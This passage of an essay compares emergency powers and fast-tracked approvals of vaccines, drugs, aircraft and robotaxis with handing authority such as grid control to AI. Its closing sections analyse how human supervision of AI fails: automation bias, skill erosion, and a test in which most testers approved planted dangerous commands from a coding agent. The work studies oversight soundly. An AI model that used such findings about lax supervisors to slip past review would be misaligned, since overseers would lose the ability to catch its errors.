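Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A correlation of about that size can appear even if emergencies do no harm, because troubled democracies may be more likely both to declare emergencies and to erode. Suppose that, with or without an emergency, 5 per cent of 100 healthy democracies and 20 per cent of 100 troubled ones will erode. If 10 of the healthy countries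 and 40 of the troubled ones declare an emergency, 17 per cent of the countries that declare one will erode, compared with 11 per cent of the rest, which makes the first group about 55 per cent more likely to erode.

Researchers can control for measurable signs of trouble, but they can't measure a government's plans to weaken the courts until it acts on them. Lührmann and Rooney accept that an emergency may be partly a symptom, and compare it to a fever, which can be a sign of serious illness and may also make it worse.

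The crisis behind an emergency may also damage democracy in ways that don't depend on emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers these powers as one route from terrorist attacks to democratic decline, but tentatively concludes that the growth of the state's repressive apparatus and the corrosion of democratic politics are more important routes.

Comparing how countries with different rules cope with similar disasters can bring us closer to a cause. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) looked at natural disasters, which governments can't easily invent. They found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They also found, unexpectedly, that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages, after controlling for the severity of each disaster.

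If sweeping emergency powers cause more deaths in disasters, that seriously weakens the argument that concentrated power saves lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries don't choose their constitutions at random. A state with poor hospitals and weak local government might give its president sweeping powers because it has no other way to respond to disasters, and more people would die there under any constitution.

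Governments seem to obey the legal limits on declaring emergencies most of the time. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful in countries that require a second chamber's approval, perhaps because this adds a rule that governments can break. A government can still abuse its powers after a lawful declaration, or without declaring an emergency at all. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has governed through presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree, which a count of declared emergencies would not include.

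The pandemic reached almost every country at about the same time, which let researchers compare how governments responded. Seraphine Maerz and colleagues compared governments' violations of democratic standards in 2020 with their public health results, and found no sign that the violations had saved lives. Magnus Lundgren and colleagues studied about 180 countries in the first half of that year and found that weak democracies that had prepared poorly for a pandemic were the most likely to declare an emergency. This supports the idea that emergencies are partly a symptom of existing weaknesses. Governments were also more likely to declare an emergency when others in their region had done so, perhaps because it then looked less drastic. Similarly, a minister who wants to suspend the veto would find it easier if the neighbouring ministry had just suspended its own.

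### The argument over the ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments never fully give up their emergency powers. Government grows quickly in a war or a depression and shrinks afterwards, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. By the time the crisis ends, some officials and businesses depend on the new agencies, courts have approved the new powers, and the public has got used to them.

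Powers that survive one crisis can be used in the next. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in March 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies. The Congressional Research Service calls this authority "somewhat questionable", but Congress approved his action within three days.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea of a ratchet, in which each crisis permanently reduces liberty, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). If that were so, Americans should have very little liberty by now, but they can criticise a war far more freely than they could in 1918. A measure may also outlast a crisis because it reflects something people learned. Deposit insurance came out of the banking crisis of 1933, and few people would want to abolish it because of its origins. Posner and Vermeule want courts and legislatures to defer to the executive in an emergency because it has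 better information and can act faster, and because delay can also kill people.

Higgs could reply that 1918 is the wrong comparison, because his claim is about what would have happened without the crisis, and civil rights movements may have won back more liberty than emergencies took away. But nobody can observe a history without the crisis, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claim.

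In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule concede that law does little to restrain a president, and argue that elections and public opinion do so instead. This fits some of the evidence. Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office, and Trump ended Biden's West Bank emergency the day he returned. But Trump also declared the border emergency again that day, and both presidents renewed most of the emergencies they inherited. Higgs also expects a crisis to change public opinion itself. And a president who gains power by declaring an emergency isn't a neutral judge of whether one exists. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), Goitein warns that leaders may be tempted to invent crises as well as exploit them.

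Posner and Vermeule seem right that a power's survival doesn't prove that it does harm. A more useful question is whether a legislature would grant the same power today if nobody already held it. Deposit insurance would pass easily. The energy emergency might not, and Diamond argues that the president uses it to avoid asking Congress. Requiring a fresh vote for renewal, instead of an annual notice, would put the question to the legislature. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman would also require a larger majority at each successive renewal.

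### When the borrower is an AI

If an AI ran the grid during a storm, a minister or parliament would decide whether to renew its authority. That is a helpful difference from a president, who can sign the renewal of his own powers. The AI may not even want to keep its authority. But most of what Higgs describes happens on the side that grants the authority, and it could happen just as easily if the AI didn't care. Factories would come to rely on cheaper electricity and the grid company on lower wage costs, and both would lobby for renewal.

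Time limits on AI authority would need to be much shorter. Greenblatt thinks AIs might work more than thirty times as fast as humans. At thirty times human speed, an AI could do fifteen years of human work in a Roman dictator's six months. A limit that allowed only six months' worth of human work would end after about six days, so the twelve days before the French parliament has to vote would be too long.

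Posner and Vermeule's defence of discretion is weaker here because it depends on elections. Voters can remove the minister who signed the order but not the AI, which also doesn't grow old or retire. A new president sometimes ends a predecessor's emergencies because he has promised voters something different, but a new model from the same company has no such reason to do so, and it may share the old model's faults if that model helped train it.

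The largest difference between past emergency powers and authority handed to AI is probably whether the institution that granted the power can still do the work when the grant ends. When a Roman dictator resigned, the consuls still knew how to command an army, and the Reichstag of 1924 still knew how to pass a budget. Suppose a grid company has 100 dispatchers when an AI takes over and needs 60 to run the network by hand. If a fifth of them leave each year and the company hires no replacements, it will have 64 after two years and 51 after three. Parliament could vote every year on whether to renew the AI's authority and keep its full legal right to refuse, but by the end of the third year a refusal would leave the grid without enough people to run it.

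## What happened when new technologies were approved faster than usual?

Emergency laws give power to people, but regulators are similarly cautious about medicines and machines. A company tests a new drug, aircraft or driverless car on a small scale, a regulator reviews the results, and only then may the public use it. When regulators have hurried this process, somebody has usually counted the injuries afterwards, so we know more about the consequences than we do about those of most emergency laws.

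A regulator can approve a technology faster by overlapping steps that normally follow one another, accepting weaker evidence, letting the manufacturer check its own work, or skipping a step. The damage seems to depend much more on which of these the regulator did than on how much time it saved.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Before 2020, the fastest-developed vaccine was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their Covid-19 vaccine in eleven months. Normally, a company tests a vaccine on a few dozen people to look for obvious harm, then on several hundred to choose a dose, and then on thousands to see whether it prevents disease. It waits for each result before paying for the next phase, and it expands production last. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech ran the phases as one continuous trial, chose a dose from the early results, and began the large phase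 in July. They also started making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

The trial was as large as usual, with about 43,500 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine reduced cases by about 95 per cent. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people gave a similar result.

Overlapping the steps mostly put money at risk. If a vaccine failed, the company had wasted its factory time, but nobody had to take the doses. Merck dropped both its candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early trials.

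The companies did cut the time they spent monitoring participants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose before emergency use, compared with six months for full approval. But a few more months of monitoring would not have made the trial larger. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, so a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 had only about a 20 per cent chance of appearing even once.

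Rare side effects did appear later. In April 2021, American regulators recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder in about 6.8 million doses. One similar case had occurred in the company's trial of about 44,000 people, but nobody could tell whether it was due to chance. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, affected roughly one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose. Researchers running a trial at the normal pace would probably have missed or misread these problems too.

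In terms of the cost-of-waiting rule, *d* was low and *W* was enormous. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use. A month's delay would clearly have led to a very large number of additional deaths, though dividing the total by twelve doesn't give that number, because the benefit wasn't spread evenly over the year.

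### The swine flu programme of 1976

The American government had also hurried a vaccine in 1976, with much worse results. In February, a new strain of influenza infected a couple of hundred soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. More than 500 vaccinated people developed the syndrome. Some of them would have had it anyway, but later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

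In a real pandemic, that risk would have been well worth taking. The government's main mistake was misjudging the threat. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Russell Alexander, an adviser, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. There was still no sign of an epidemic by autumn, but the programme had no point at which anyone had to ask whether it was still needed.

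Pfizer also made doses early, but giving them to the public still depended on a result that could have stopped the rollout. In 1976, officials left out that condition. An energy ministry could follow Pfizer's example by training an AI for the storm, connecting it and rehearsing the switch before deciding whether to go ahead with the switch.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for some patients in hospital with COVID-19. It relied on laboratory work and reports on small numbers of patients. Doctors knew the drug's side effects from decades of use, so the risk looked small.

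A large British trial called RECOVERY, which assigned treatments at random, had already started recruiting patients that month. On 5 June, its investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine didn't help. Within 28 days of being assigned a treatment, 27 per cent of the 1,561 patients on the drug had died, compared with 25 per cent of the 3,155 on ordinary care. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June.

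A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen about 27 deaths instead of 25, and could have kept prescribing it for years without noticing anything wrong. The trial answered the question in less than three months. Later that June it also showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among the sickest patients. An emergency is a poor excuse for using a treatment without testing it, at least where thousands of patients are available and hospitals can agree on a simple protocol.

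### Drugs approved before the proof

The FDA has a permanent version of this bargain, called accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 after years of pressure from people with AIDS. As ICER's *Strengthening the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains, the FDA approves a drug based on its effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. For a cancer drug, that measure might be whether tumours shrink, while patients mainly want to know whether the drug will help them live longer or feel better.

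By the end of 2024, the FDA had granted 344 accelerated approvals, and 189 of them, or 54 per cent, had become full approvals, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval*. Most of the recent ones are for cancer. *Predictors of withdrawal* reports that of 167 cancer approvals granted up to 2022, 61 per cent had been confirmed by August 2024, 19 per cent had been withdrawn and 20 per cent were still pending. BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) counts 124 cancer approvals confirmed and 31 withdrawn, so about one in five of those resolved was withdrawn.

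That may be a reasonable failure rate for people with few other options, but the time it takes to get answers is harder to defend. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still under verification were past their deadlines. It also found that 23 withdrawn approvals that had relied on trials without a comparison group had stayed in place for an average of five years, and one for more than ten.

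Evidence is much harder to get once a drug is on sale. Few patients want to join a trial that may give them something else when their doctor can prescribe the new drug. The company is already earning money from the drug and has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. If the trial fails, the regulator has to take away something that patients believe is keeping them alive. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA didn't get it off the market until 2023.

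The FDA argues that only 6 per cent of products at least ten years past accelerated approval are still on sale without confirmation, according to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. A few of these, such as antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, cannot be tested ethically because a trial would mean infecting people. The figure is a fair answer to the charge that the FDA never enforces the confirmation requirement. But ten years is a long time to take an unproven drug, and confirmation may still not be direct evidence of benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trials also relied on indirect measures.

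The FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how a regulator can be tempted to use accelerated approval when the evidence falls short of its ordinary standard. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis appeared to show a benefit at a high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was not sufficient evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA still approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had until 2030 to confirm that clearing amyloid helped patients.

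Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation called the process "rife with irregularities". Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Very few patients ever received it, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. In effect, Medicare restored the stage that the regulator had skipped, which it could do only because it made its own payment decisions and judged the evidence for itself.

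In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report on progress every six months and gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The first change is probably the most important, because the FDA can require the trial while the company still wants approval and patients can't yet get the drug outside the trial. Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs typically take three years or more to produce results, so it is too early to say how well the reform works.

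Making accelerated approval stricter could also backfire. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* worry that the FDA often grants regular approval on the same indirect measures, without requiring anyone to confirm that the drug works. A drug that avoids the stricter route this way still reaches patients just as early.

### How much harm does waiting do?

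Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients would have lost if the FDA had made them wait. They looked at 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020 and about 179,000 Medicare patients who received the drugs before the drugs' status was settled. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life in total, or an average of roughly five months each.

The results were very uneven. More than half of the patients received drugs with no proven effect on survival, and 17 per cent received them for uses that companies later withdrew. Three approvals produced 68 per cent of the benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The estimate covers only survival and spending, not side effects that made people's last months worse.

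A stricter regulator could have kept most of the benefit by approving only those three uses early, but it would have had to know in advance which ones they were. This strongly supports approving some uses early, but gives fairly weak support for treating every promising measurement alike.

The right standard also depends on what happens to people who wait. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which soon kills nearly all patients, they put the best limit at roughly 25 per cent. For some milder conditions, they found even 2.5 per cent too lenient.

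A dying patient can reasonably choose a drug that will probably fail, because the patient who might benefit also bears most of the loss if the choice is bad. A minister who gives an AI control of the power grid chooses for millions of people, most of whom have much more to lose than an extra hour without electricity. The cancer figures support fast approval when waiting is very dangerous, but they don't apply easily to a power grid in a calm year.

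### The Boeing 737 MAX

In July 2011, American Airlines announced a large order for Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, which isn't unusually quick for a modified aircraft. Boeing saved time by presenting the changes as small, so that regulators would treat the MAX as a variant and airlines wouldn't have to retrain pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

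The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. Engineers later gave it much more authority by extending it to low speeds and letting it move the tail about four times as far at each activation, but nobody repeated the checks that the original version had passed. It still acted on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow. In October 2019, an international review led by Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never assessed MCAS as a complete function.

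Boeing employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. The FAA had long delegated such work because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and American airlines had an excellent safety record in the years before the MAX. But the employees who checked the aircraft worked for a company that was losing sales to Airbus, and the FAA didn't know enough to notice what they had left out.

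On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people.

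The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had assumed, for example, that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic.

The second crash is more troubling for a staged handover because, after the first, the FAA had a known fault, a plausible explanation and a forecast of more deaths, and still left all the aircraft in service. Other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did on 13 March. Airlines had hundreds of them in their schedules, and the FAA seems to have required proof that the aircraft was unsafe before acting.

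The FAA has since shown that a regulator can take back work it has delegated. From November 2019, its own inspectors issued the safety certificate for each new MAX. The agency let Boeing resume some of that work only in September 2025, on alternate weeks.

### Driverless cars in California

California comes closest to a staged handover. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy them commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, and the company must also present a structured safety case. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may charge passengers.

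Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to measure crash rates. Waymo, the largest operator, compares its cars with human drivers who have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car as dangerous as those drivers would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash, and a car twice as dangerous would have a 69 per cent chance. Engineers also learn a lot from near misses and simulations, but much of the evidence about injuries can only come after the company has permission to expand, so the regulator's ability to reverse that permission is unusually important.

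On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (CPUC, 2023). Within days, one Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete and two others were in collisions, one of them with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it agreed, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023).

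On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect her underneath, so it then pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes how Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. Cruise later paid a $500,000 fine.

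California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited the cars' performance and misleading information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, which put it back at the first stage. It could apply to have the suspended permits reinstated, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

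Waymo went on growing, and its record is now very good. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and Waymo calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 841 fewer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of the company, studied an earlier period of about 50 million miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. But the institute also warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

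*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This result depends on the cars improving with experience and on the public continuing to accept them, which one badly handled crash could put at risk.

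Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, however, because the human crash rates come from ordinary streets. In November 2025, the company opened freeway rides to the public and the DMV greatly enlarged the area where it could operate, although the record that made this expansion look safe came mostly from slower roads. CBS News reported that Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County at the time.

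Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that California's DMV imposed restrictions, and that Waymo made changes and recalled thousands of cars in June. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country.

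So a regulator can move a system back a stage, and in Waymo's case the DMV did so before anyone was hurt. The ban let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where its record is strongest, so the DMV didn't have to choose between ignoring the problem and shutting down the whole service. The state's new rules explicitly allow targeted limits, such as on location, speed and fleet size. A ministry that could only suspend its grid AI completely would probably wait longer to act.

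California also had an easy fallback, because people could still drive or take a taxi with a driver. A ban may not be safer, though, because it sends some passengers back to human drivers, and Waymo's figures for street driving can't show whether those passengers are better or worse off on a freeway.

A software repair is much less reliable than a ban. Waymo can update all its cars at once, and its November recalls covered all 4,488 of them, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). But it had no remedy ready for the freeway problem. Federal investigators are also asking why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).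 Regulators therefore need to test a repair before accepting it as a reason to leave authority in place.

### How soon did anyone notice?

The cases differ greatly in how long a faulty product stayed in use.

| Product | Time from wide use or permission to halt | What led to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 45 days, then a ten-day pause | Six unusual clotting cases |
| Cruise cars | 75 days | A crash and a misleading account of it |
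| Swine flu vaccine | 76 days | Cases of paralysis, and no pandemic |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 79 days | A randomised trial |
| Boeing 737 MAX | About 22 months | Two crashes |
| Withdrawn cancer drugs tested without a comparison group | 5 years on average | Usually, failed or missing confirmation |

People noticed harm quickly when it was unusual. Doctors rarely see a healthy person paralysed a few weeks after an injection, but they often see cancer patients die, and a death on a useless drug looks like any other. Only a comparison group can reveal that the drug is useless. An AI that blacked out a city would be easy to catch, but if an AI made slightly worse decisions every day, the problem might be as hard to detect as hydroxychloroquine's failure was for an individual doctor.

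Overlapping the steps seems to have done the least damage, because a bad result could still stop the next step. Weaker evidence was sometimes worth accepting, especially for people who were dying, but the promised proof too often came late. The Boeing 737 MAX did the most obvious harm, after Boeing widened the software's authority and largely checked its own work. We can't estimate how often delegation fails from these cases, though, because they are famous ones, and delegated checks that worked well never led to a congressional inquiry.

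Vaccinating a small group first might have helped most in 1976. Suppose the government had vaccinated one million people and then monitored them for six weeks. At one added case per 100,000, the vaccine would have caused about ten cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, on top of the roughly two normally expected in a group that size over six weeks. The increase would probably have been clear, and hundreds of people would have avoided the illness. But if the pandemic had been real, the six-week delay could have killed far more people than the vaccine harmed. The government could have reduced that risk by starting with the people most vulnerable to influenza and keeping the remaining doses ready in case the virus began to spread.

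## Why does strong performance weaken support for waiting?

A minister may want to end a probationary stage simply because it is going well. Suppose there is no storm and no rival, and the grid's AI has run for months without a serious mistake. It plainly does better than the dispatchers, who now seem mainly to add a ten-minute delay.

According to Mills, supporters of a handover point to self-driving cars, and the example shows how strong their case can be. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would kill 200. Each year of delay would then mean 800 more deaths. The government can't defend the delay on the grounds that the cars are imperfect, because human drivers are worse. Waymo's injury figures suggest that this comparison is no longer hypothetical. By the same reasoning, it would be unethical to refuse a handover to an AI that could prevent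 disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

Dario Amodei's reply to Axios put legitimacy above efficiency. According to Castro, he compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, in which a central ruler might decide faster but that wouldn't justify giving up self-government. This is a good argument against letting an AI decide which towns lose power, but a weaker one against letting it balance supply and demand. Amodei himself thinks that automating some tasks would save lives. Legitimacy also doesn't settle how long a stage should last, since an elected parliament could legitimately vote to end one early. The case for waiting to automate tasks has to rest on what the AI's record leaves unknown.

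### What a clean record can show

Suppose the AI saves 10 per decision compared with the dispatchers, because it wastes less fuel and makes fewer small mistakes. A serious failure would cost 10,000, and the AI has made 1,000 decisions without one.

If an AI system fails on a fraction *r* of its decisions, the chance that it makes *n* decisions in a row without failing is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call that rate the 95 per cent upper bound, and it is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record.

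| Clean decisions | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected loss at that rate, per decision | Gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 10 |

After 1,000 clean decisions, the AI could still be losing three times as much as it gains. It needs about 3,000 before the bound falls to the break-even point. At 400 instructions a shift, that takes only eight shifts, so a clean record can settle the question quickly when failures are moderately expensive. The savings are visible from the first day in either case, but if a failure would black out the country and cost 10 million, the AI needs 3 million clean decisions, which would take nearly seven years at three shifts a day.

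The bound is cautious, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now estimate it at about 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss almost exactly 10. A company that makes thousands of small, unrelated bets could reasonably use that estimate, but a country with only one grid has more reason to use the bound.

Driverless cars show how slow this can be. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND's calculation that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do as well. Waymo had covered about that distance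 by June 2026, nearly three years after California let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Engineers could gather that record from cars already in use because each crash is small enough that a city can survive many of them.

The formula also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees with the researcher Phil Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. But it defends the calculation as a check, because a safety claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. It also says that developers start with other evidence, such as the precautions in the design, and should ask how much the driving adds to it. In the grid case, too, a ministry with good reasons to trust the design needs fewer clean decisions.

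### How supervisors stop checking

A clean record is evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Everyone notices a blackout, but if a dispatcher confirms a bad instruction that happens to do no harm that day, the ministry will count it as a success.

People often miss such errors because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its bad advice. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

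*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Ten correct suggestions didn't justify that much trust, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten right in a row. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

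Training doesn't remove the problem. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given sound ones.

A better AI can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This is the most direct evidence that good performance itself weakens supervision, though it is a single experiment.

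Supervisors may lose skill as well as attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports that after hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. The colonoscopy study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have contributed to the drop.

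### How programmers supervise coding agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents all day, which makes them a closer match for the dispatchers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as Claude Code's success on the hardest tasks set by the company's own staff doubled, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Customers also grant AI more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve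 each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

That would be a move from the grid's approval stage to its veto stage, which could be sensible. But we can't tell from the data whether people interrupt at the right moments, and heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic later ran a test similar to the one proposed above for the dispatchers, in which an auditor adds bad instructions to the queue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and approved the agent's actions as they went. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated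 check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because business customers who adopt the automated check complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that manual approval would look weak even after a large correction.

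Missed failures also make a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If supervisors notice only a fraction *c* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean decisions rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*c* × *n*). If they notice 13.6 per cent, 1,000 such decisions are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.2 per cent, and the AI needs about 22,000 of them, rather than 3,000, to reach the break-even point.

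In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default was a reasonable response to a safeguard that barely worked, but it gave software a job that people used to do, on the grounds that people did it poorly.

Supervisors who miss errors often don't know it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the automatic tests. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

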